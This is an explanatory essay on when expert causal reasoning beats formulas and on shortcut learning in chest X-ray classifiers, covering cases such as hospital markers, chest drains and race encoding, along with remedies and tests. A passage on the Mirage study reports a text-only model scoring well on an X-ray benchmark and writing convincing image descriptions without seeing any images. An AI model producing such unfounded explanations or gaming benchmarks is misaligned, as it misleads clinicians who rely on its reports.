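The second row shows that deaths fell by more than half before anyone washed in chlorine, which seems to count against Semmelweis's explanation. He pointed out that another assistant, who rarely took part in autopsies, had replaced him during those months. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis returned, which supports his explanation and also implies that he had been infecting patients himself.

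Most of Semmelweis's colleagues were not convinced. According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025), a Copenhagen professor named Levy thought that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill anybody, and that the fall in deaths was a statistical fluctuation. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, also attributed the fall to natural variation.

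At the time, it was reasonable to worry that the drop in deaths was due to chance. The monthly death rate in 1841 had ranged from under 1% to over 22%, and the first published results covered only seven months of handwashing, with a death rate of 3.0%. The rate for the previous five months appeared to be 5.6% but was probably 7.8%, because somebody seems to have recorded 912 births in February instead of 312. But by early 1849, chance was no longer a believable explanation. Of 6,189 women, 122 had died, whereas about 700 would have died at the rate of the early 1840s.

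Levy's other objection relied on mechanistic reasoning and was wrong. A tiny amount of matter can kill if it contains bacteria, which multiply, but nobody in the dispute knew this. Howick uses the case to argue that doctors shouldn't wait for a mechanism when they have strong evidence from comparing groups of patients. Many doctors adopted handwashing while rejecting Semmelweis's theory. Lynøe and colleagues believe that his results would have met less resistance if he had presented handwashing as a "black box procedure", without his hypothesis.

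This may be true, but Semmelweis would probably never have tried chlorine without a causal idea. The idea was also incomplete. He thought the danger came from corpses, so at first he had the doctors wash only when they entered the clinic. In the autumn of 1847, infection spread from a living patient with cancer of the womb to women the doctors examined after her. He then told the doctors to wash between patients as well. His causal idea helped him decide what to try, but the death rates were much better evidence that washing worked.

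### Experts compared with formulas

Historians remember CAST and Semmelweis because they are dramatic cases, so the two are a poor sample of expert reasoning. Comparing how often experts and another method are right on the same cases is more informative.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the first comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Both predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. A formula might be a weighted sum of test scores and facts about the person's history. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

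In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The difference was small in the rest. More experienced clinicians did not do noticeably better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

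Grove and Meehl had looked at the exceptions in an earlier paper and counted eight studies that favoured the clinicians. The eight did not come from any particular field. They thought the most likely explanation was chance, together with the fact that the clinicians often had more information than the formula used.

These studies tested informal judgement, not explicit causal models. They aren't direct evidence about informal causal reasoning either, because a clinician who predicts a relapse may be relying on a general impression, with no mechanism in mind. The formulas were also short and readable, so their success doesn't show that people should trust opaque models. They probably succeeded partly because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired clinician may not.

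### Broken legs

Meehl thought that experts should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the 90%. Nobody has collected statistics on professors with broken legs, but people know that a broken leg makes it hard to go out, and this causal knowledge is enough to justify setting the equation's prediction aside.

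The example works because the fact is certain, its effect is large and the formula leaves it out. Most of experts' reasons for disagreeing with a formula are weaker. In 1989 Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions seem to make too many, so they spoil more predictions than they correct.

The earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays shows that accuracy depends on when an expert overrules the classifier. The classifier was right on 920, and the radiologist was right on 30 of the 100 films on which they disagreed. If she overrules it on all 100, only 880 of the final reports are right. If she overrules it on only ten films, where she knows something decisive that it doesn't, such as that a white patch is scar tissue from an old operation, and is right on nine of them, the total rises to 928. On a yes-or-no question, overruling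 a source improves accuracy only if the expert is right more than half the times she does it.

### What happens when experts overrule an algorithm

Breast screening provides a recent test. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, a panel discussed any mammogram that the software or either of the two radiologists had flagged. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked at what the panel did next. These are their figures for mammograms that only one reader had flagged:

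| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |

The panel overruled the software more than 95% of the time. It recalled three times as many women flagged by one radiologist as women flagged by the software, but found fewer than half as many cancers among them. This suggests that the panel gave too little weight to the software and too much to colleagues. It isn't proof, because the 86 women recalled after the software flagged them may have been the few with obvious signs of cancer, and there may have been hardly any other cancers among the 1,800 whom the panel did not recall.

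In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones, while the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The successful judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

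Experts can also fail to overrule a system when they should. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate mistakes into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice, even though both groups had taken a course on using AI. Written cases are easier to control than real patients, but the result gives reason to doubt that a doctor's causal knowledge will reliably catch an AI system's errors.

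These studies support letting experts overrule a system with a better record only when the experts have specific reasons that somebody can check. They don't support ignoring experts, since a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm, and researchers could identify those judges by tracking their results.

### When mechanistic reasoning is strong evidence

Howick accepts that mechanistic reasoning has often failed, but he thinks good examples of it should count as evidence, just as good trials count for more than bad ones. The causal chain must have no gaps, and the reasoning must allow for chance and for the body's complexity. These requirements are hard to meet because drugs often have unexpected effects. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

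Howick's example of successful causal reasoning is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Anyone who understands how breathing works can infer that shrinking the obstruction will make breathing easier, at least after the short-term swelling that the treatment can cause. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients did breathe better. Howick doubts that the trial was ethically justified.

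The example is convincing, but clinical studies had already supplied most of the evidence, and the remaining step was a short piece of mechanical reasoning. The treatment of scabies is similar. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* quotes the 19th-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote that doctors could always cure scabies once they knew that a parasite caused it. The paper treats this as overconfidence, since few diseases have a cure that never fails. Still, killing the parasite is much more likely to help patients than suppressing early heartbeats, because fewer steps can go wrong.

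*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* proposes more detailed standards. Ideally, researchers should demonstrate each important part of the mechanism in several types of cell or tissue and in several species. They should also show that strengthening that part and blocking it each have measurable effects at doses that could occur in a living body. The reasoning behind encainide and flecainide would not have met Howick's conditions, because nobody had shown that removing early heartbeats reduced deaths.

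Experts may not be able to tell in advance whether they have met the conditions. A cardiologist in 1985 might well have said that the chain was complete, and the gap became obvious only after the trial. Howick's conditions are therefore most useful for rejecting weak arguments. A doctor should give little weight to a chain with an untested step, but seeing no gap is less reassuring when the system is as complicated as the heart.

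When experts reason with explicit models, such as those behind weather forecasts, a record of predictions can help to settle how reliable their reasoning is. Astronomers predict eclipses to within seconds, and there are signs of progress in predicting how drugs affect heart rhythms. Lane and Tinker explain that standard safety tests on new drugs concentrated on one electrical channel in heart cells and one interval on the electrocardiogram. The tests kept dangerous drugs off the market but also flagged harmless ones. A newer scheme measures a drug's effect on several channels and puts the results into equations for a human heart cell.

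In 2019 Zhihua Li and colleagues tested this model on 16 drugs that they had not used to build it. They had fixed the model and its performance targets beforehand, and the model met every target for ranking and classifying the drugs by risk. Sixteen drugs is a small sample, but passing such a test is a much better reason to trust a causal account than finding it plausible.

### Scoring causal predictions

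People could learn how much weight experts' causal accounts deserve in each field by recording predictions based on those accounts and checking them. Drug development already provides a rough version of this test. Most drugs that reach clinical trials have some mechanistic argument behind them, and Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) note that only about 10% of these programmes end in approval. They also found that programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. This fits the claim in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* that better-informed mechanistic reasoning can lead to better-justified predictions. However, bad reasoning doesn't explain every failure, because companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons.

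Scoring the experts directly would be better. A common method is to ask for a probability and square the difference between it and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked more than 100 oncologists to forecast the results of randomized cancer trials, and on average the forecasts were no better than saying 50% every time. The questions were difficult because researchers tend to run trials when the answer is uncertain. The oncologists could also use earlier results, so their forecasts didn't test reasoning from mechanisms alone.

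A study of radiologists could test whether a causal explanation is evidence of accuracy beyond the radiologist's stated confidence. Each radiologist would write down a diagnosis, its probability and the causal reason for it before anyone knew the correct diagnosis, and other experts would rate how complete the reason was. If diagnoses with complete reasons were correct more often than equally confident diagnoses without them, a doctor choosing between two reports would have grounds to give the explanation extra weight. If not, she should judge each radiologist by their record on similar films.

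## What a good test score can hide in chest X-ray classifiers

Developers can score a classifier on thousands of stored X-rays in an afternoon, whereas a radiologist builds up a record one patient at a time. The score measures how well the classifier did on those X-rays, but not whether it used anything in the lungs. Researchers have repeatedly found chest X-ray classifiers that owed much of their success to something other than the lungs.

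### A pneumonia classifier at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether a neural network for reading X-rays also works at hospitals that did not supply its training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, then tested all three on films that were not in the training data. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

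| Training films | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | Both sets pooled | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network in the last row had a high AUC of 0.931 on pooled new films from its two training hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. More strangely, the pooled score was higher than its score on either training hospital's films alone, which was 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

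False alarms followed the same pattern. When the researchers set the network's threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, the network wrongly flagged 77% of the films without pneumonia at NIH and 55% at Mount Sinai, but only 29% in the pooled set.

Pneumonia was far more common in the films from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the pairs that determine the pooled AUC consist of a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free film from NIH. A network can rank these pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital.

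### What the hospital alone is worth

Imagine a classifier that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai film a score of 1 and every NIH film a score of 0. It ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. Let s be the share of pneumonia films that have the cue (the sensitivity) and c the share of other films that lack it (the specificity). Then

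AUC = s·c + ½[s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c] = (s + c) / 2.

Of the 15,868 pneumonia films from the two hospitals, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so s is 0.915. Of the 138,648 other films, 110,767 came from NIH, so c is 0.799. The AUC is therefore (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test films, which had a slightly different mix.

The same counts can account for almost all of the 0.931. Suppose a network always ranks Mount Sinai films above NIH films, and ranks films from the same hospital only as well as the real network did in the separate tests. About 73.1% of pairs have a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and another film from NIH, 18.4% are both from Mount Sinai, 6.8% are both from NIH, and the remaining 1.7% are the wrong way round. The pooled AUC would be

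0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929.

This shows that a network could reach the pooled score without reading lungs any better than it did to get the two separate scores, though it doesn't prove that the real network worked this way. A doctor at Mount Sinai never has to rank her patients against patients at NIH, so the relevant figure for her is 0.805.

The calculation also suggests that the drop in Indiana may not reflect any loss of ability to recognize pneumonia. The network's score there, 0.815, was at least as good as its score within either training hospital, and the internal score was misleadingly high.

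Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Another network classified portable X-rays at Mount Sinai by whether they came from a ward or the emergency department, and was correct on all 6,254 test films. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

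A classifier can recognize a cue easily and still gain very little predictive accuracy from it. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward films and 32.8% of the emergency films, and there were about 13 times as many ward films. By the formula above, a classifier that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51.

### Changing only how common pneumonia was

Although a network can recognize hospitals, a pneumonia classifier may not use that information. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the table below, the third column applies the formula for a yes-or-no cue, and the last two give the networks' results.

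| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new films from the training hospitals. As the hospitals' pneumonia rates moved further apart, it did better on the internal test but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the researchers changed the usefulness of the cue themselves and saw the internal scores change with it.

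The results from Indiana are much less certain than the others, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. In the original comparison, performance at a new hospital was significantly worse in three of five cases. The two exceptions were the Indiana tests of networks trained at a single hospital. For the network trained at NIH, the 95% confidence interval in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop from 0.750.

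The hospitals also labelled films differently. Mount Sinai counted a film as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Labelling therefore explains some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2%, and a network may have scored worse at another hospital partly because the films there were labelled by a slightly different standard.

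### COVID-19 detectors with nearly perfect scores

In 2020 many researchers built classifiers to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often using data in which the positive and negative films came from entirely different sources. In the formula, s and c are then both 1, so a classifier that recognizes the source gets an AUC of 1 without detecting any disease.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way to see what they would learn. The 408 positive films came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and the negative films came from the NIH films that Zech and colleagues had used. The networks did very well on new films from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain.

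The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish films, where both groups came from the same region. These networks also did well on films from their own dataset and badly on films from the other. Simpler networks had the same problem. Counting Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either, which suggests that a difference in labelling was not the main cause.

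Maps of the image areas that affected the result sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the film or the position of the shoulders. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 on the negative film by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

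Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, give exact scores for a similar case. They trained one network on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and another on films from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The AUCs were:

| Training data | New films, same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Multi-hospital collection |
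|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by internal score would have picked a network that was only slightly better than chance everywhere else. The Henry Ford network's score of 0.78 also suggests that COVID-19 is hard to see on many films. If so, a perfect score should have raised suspicion.

Zhang and colleagues found part of the cause by training a network on films of healthy people to detect only differences in sharpness. It separated the positive from the negative COVIDx films with an AUC of 0.84. Its training included no films labelled as COVID-19, so it could not have learned the signs of the disease. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81.

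### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

Testing at a new hospital revealed that these classifiers relied on certain cues, because those cues did not work there. But other cues work almost everywhere, such as whether an X-ray was taken with a portable machine. Portable machines are used for patients too ill to leave their beds, who are more likely to have pneumonia at any hospital.

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it are X-rayed with a portable machine. A classifier that detects only the type of machine has an AUC of (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.70 at both. It passes external validation without using any information about the lungs. In an intensive care unit where every X-ray is portable, its AUC would be 0.5.

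Such a classifier could also mislead a doctor on an ordinary ward. She orders a portable X-ray because the patient looks very ill, the classifier gives a high score because the X-ray is portable, and she takes the score as independent confirmation of her suspicion.

*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post from the same project as the three-hospital study, describes a chest X-ray that a network ranked in the top 2.5% for pneumonia risk. The patient did have signs of pneumonia in the right lung. But according to a map of how different parts of the image affected the score, the most suspicious areas of that lung lowered it, and the lower edges of the image raised it most. Such maps are only a rough guide, but this one suggests that the network got the right answer for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

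Testing portable and ordinary films separately would expose a classifier that relies only on the type of X-ray machine, because its AUC would be 0.5 in each group. However, this test requires knowing which films are portable, and the NIH dataset does not include that information.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both of their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This may well be right, but they did not measure how much of the performance at new hospitals came from these shared cues. A randomized trial could show whether a classifier benefits patients without showing which cue it uses.

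### Shortcuts in recent models

A more recent example involves pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier that detects drains will do well on stored X-rays, but it will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks on films in which about 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with about 25% of the others. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test films where the presence or absence of a drain pointed to the right diagnosis, but only 0.23, far worse than chance, where it pointed to the wrong one. The researchers chose the films so that networks would be likely to rely on drains, and the full test set had only 100 films, so the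 experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary use.

They also tested models built on foundation models, large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to particular tasks. These did better, but at least one was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. If drains are visible in the images and predict the diagnosis in the training data, they are just as useful for prediction to a model that reads images better.

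In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among films with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is smaller than the one they cite for an older network, which had AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770. But it can't show how much the new model relies on drains, because each of its AUCs compares only films with the same drain status. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five films the researchers examined by eye, three had a drain that the labels had missed.

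A classifier can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single finding, such as a lung mass or an enlarged heart, to real X-rays with no reported abnormality. They gave the edited X-rays to four existing models, including two foundation models. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for unrelated ones. For example, in one foundation model, adding a lung mass raised an X-ray's rank for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

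This test is useful because the rest of the film should stay the same. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited films realistic. But the generator often enlarged the heart when it was supposed to add something else, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct.

Tests for models that answer questions about images have a different weakness, because the question may give away the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of that accuracy is unsurprising, since random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right.

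In their other, more worrying experiment, they took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. So a model's plausible description of a white patch in the lung is not evidence that it detected one in the image.

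These studies show that researchers can still find shortcuts in medical models when they look, but not how often shortcuts cause wrong diagnoses in hospitals. Many developers may not have looked for shortcuts, since Phuntsho and colleagues could rarely confirm external validation.

### How well the remedies work

Developers can often reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut once they know what it is. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods on X-rays of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They chose training films in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested the networks on ordinary films and on films where this relation was reversed. Some of the AUCs were:

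| Training method | Ordinary films | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and separation | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The standard network scored 0.79 both on ordinary films and on a test in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. Only a test that reversed the relation between sex and diagnosis showed how badly the network could fail.

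Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often, until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. This simple method achieved nearly all of the improvement. Adversarial training, which penalizes the network if a second network can work out the patient's sex from the first one's internal representation of the film, helped much less. The method in the last row adds a penalty for mixing information about sex with information about the disease. It raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs.

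However, rebalancing left more information about the shortcut in the network. The researchers could still identify a patient's sex 67% of the time from the part of the representation that the network used for diagnosis, compared with 54% for the method in the last row and 50% for guessing. *MIMM-X* (2025) introduced two shortcuts at once, sex and age, and found that rebalancing and its own method left the least information about them, while most other methods left a substantial amount. The remaining information doesn't necessarily affect a network's diagnoses, but it could if developers later retrain the network on other data.

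Kina and Petersen corrected their pneumothorax classifier without retraining it. For example, if 75% of the training patients with a drain had a pneumothorax and 25% of those without a drain did, the odds were 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 3 in the second. A network that has learned this difference will give higher scores to films with drains. Dividing the odds by 3 for films with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for films without one corrects for the difference. A score of 60% with a drain becomes 33%, and a score of 40% without one becomes 67%, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

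A more flexible version of this correction raised the AUC on the misleading films from 0.23 to 0.73, which shows that the network had learned something about the lungs as well as the drains. On the films where relying on the drain gave the right answer, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well the network could diagnose a pneumothorax without help from the drain. The correction works only if a person or another program can tell whether each new patient has a drain.

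Cooke and colleagues instead added their edited films to the training data. This improved the AUC by 3% to 19% on internal tests and by 1% to 11% on external ones for five of six findings. But models trained on much larger collections did better on some external data. The new model also tended to miss a second disease when a patient had two, probably because each edited film had only one added finding.

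These results are better than the disappointing ones from general methods for making models invariant, but the tasks were easier because, in most of these experiments, the researchers had chosen the shortcut and knew which films contained it. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, Müller and Berens also found that the remedies made little difference until the shortcut matched the right answer in more than about 85% of the training images. Many real cues match the right answer less often than that, so they may do less harm and removing them may help less.

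In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tried to prevent shortcut learning without labelling the shortcut in every film. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of films without the shortcut, then trained a second network on the full dataset while pushing it to match the teacher at several stages of processing. In many cases the second network did about as well as one trained entirely on clean data. But the shortcuts in their chest X-ray tests were artificial marks and noise, so the researchers knew which films were clean. With real films, someone has to choose the clean set, and they are unlikely to exclude films because of a cue they have never suspected.

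## Telling a shortcut from a signal that experts have missed

When a classifier relies on a cue that makes no sense to experts, the cue may be an artefact or a real sign of disease that the experts have missed. Developers could throw away a discovery if they dismiss every such cue, but if they trust one that is an artefact, they could give hospitals a classifier that fails on the patients who most need a diagnosis.

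### Chest drains and painful knees

Chest drains, the cue that misled the pneumothorax classifiers, are easy to recognize as a shortcut because doctors know that a drain is inserted after someone diagnoses a collapsed lung. It therefore can't help anyone make the initial diagnosis.

A shortcut is harder to tell from a real signal in the case of knee pain. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since many people with low grades have severe pain and some with severe damage have very little. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade leaves out. The difference matters for treatment because a surgeon can help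 only if the cause is in the knee.

In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tried to settle this by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, using each person's pain score for the knee in the image. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. A network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would probably have missed what they missed, but this one could use anything in the image that correlated with pain.

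On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the extra pain comes from something in the knee that the grade misses.

If the network could recognize a patient's race from the X-ray, it could predict more pain for Black patients without having found anything wrong with their knees, and its predictions would still account for part of the gap. The researchers therefore checked the predictions within each racial group, where recognizing race would not help. The predictions still matched pain better than the grade did. The researchers also found no evidence that the network relied on body weight, artefacts in the image or the practices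 of one recruitment site.

Pierson and colleagues also trained a network on X-rays that included no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, which would be about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average. Pierson and colleagues think this shows the value of diverse training data, which would make sense if some kinds of damage are more common in Black patients. But those networks could also have reduced the gap more partly because they recognized race, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

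Nobody knows what the network detects. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly measure account for only 73% of the variation in its predictions. The predictions are weak, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The cue might also be a consequence of pain rather than a cause. For example, someone with a sore knee may put less weight on it while standing at the machine. Such a cue would help estimate pain but would not be a reason to operate.

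The two cases differ in what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence about how drains relate to collapsed lungs, but almost none about what connects the knee network's cue to pain. This uncertainty could affect decisions about surgery. In a simulation that Pierson and colleagues call speculative, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

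### Encoding a cue without relying on it

The worry about race is realistic. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from datasets not used in training. Networks could also recognize race in hand and neck X-rays, mammograms and chest CT scans.

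The researchers looked for an explanation but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. They could still predict it after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

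This may not be true of every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not generalize well to other institutions. The study suggests that they inferred race indirectly, from characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in large populations.

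Gichoya and colleagues suspect that medical AI systems use race to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments do not test this. They trained networks to predict race, and a network that can learn to do that may still not use race when it is trained to detect pneumonia.

A network can encode a cue without relying on it. It encodes a patient's sex if someone can work out the sex from the network's internal activity. It relies on sex if changing only the cues to sex would change its diagnosis. Researchers usually measure encoding with a "probe", a simple formula fitted to predict the cue from the network's internal activity.

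Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, show that a probe can mislead. They trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays, all but 50 of which came from women with the condition or men without it, and another on a balanced set. A probe could read sex from both networks about equally well (AUC 0.92 for the biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one). Yet the biased network got only about 26% of cases right in the group where it did worst, and the balanced one did much better. A hospital that rejected every network from which a probe could read sex would have rejected both.

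An experiment with bird pictures shows even more clearly that a network can encode a feature but hardly rely on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. An ordinary network was right only 51.6% of the time in its worst group, such as waterbirds over land. They then added a penalty during training whenever the background affected the output. Accuracy in the worst group rose to at least 93%, and with some versions of the penalty a probe could still identify the background almost perfectly.

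In 2023, Alexander Brown and colleagues proposed a way to check for shortcuts in medical models. They varied how strongly a network encoded a patient's age during training, then measured whether its performance became more or less equal across ages. If the gap in performance between ages doesn't change, the encoded information probably isn't causing it. They found that medical models often encoded age or sex, but this didn't always make their predictions unfair.

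### Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue

The most direct test is to change the cue and leave the clinical content alone. A researcher takes an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain, digitally removes the drain and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's probability of a collapsed lung drops from 90% to 30%, it was relying on the drain. Because the editing may leave traces, the researcher should also remove an irrelevant object of the same size from other films and check that this makes little difference. DeGrave and colleagues used a control of this kind when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 films. In the bird experiment, the researchers showed each test bird on both backgrounds, so any difference between the two answers came from the background.

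This test is possible only if somebody suspects the cue and can edit it. Information about race can't be painted out if it is spread over the whole image, and with the knee network, nobody knows what to remove.

Researchers can instead measure a classifier's accuracy separately for patients with both the cue and the disease, only the cue, only the disease, or neither. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 films, the patient has either both a collapsed lung and a drain or neither. In the other 100, the patient has only one of them. A classifier that detects only drains is right on 90% of the films overall but on none of those 100. Because overall accuracy can be high despite such failures, researchers often report "worst-group accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations.

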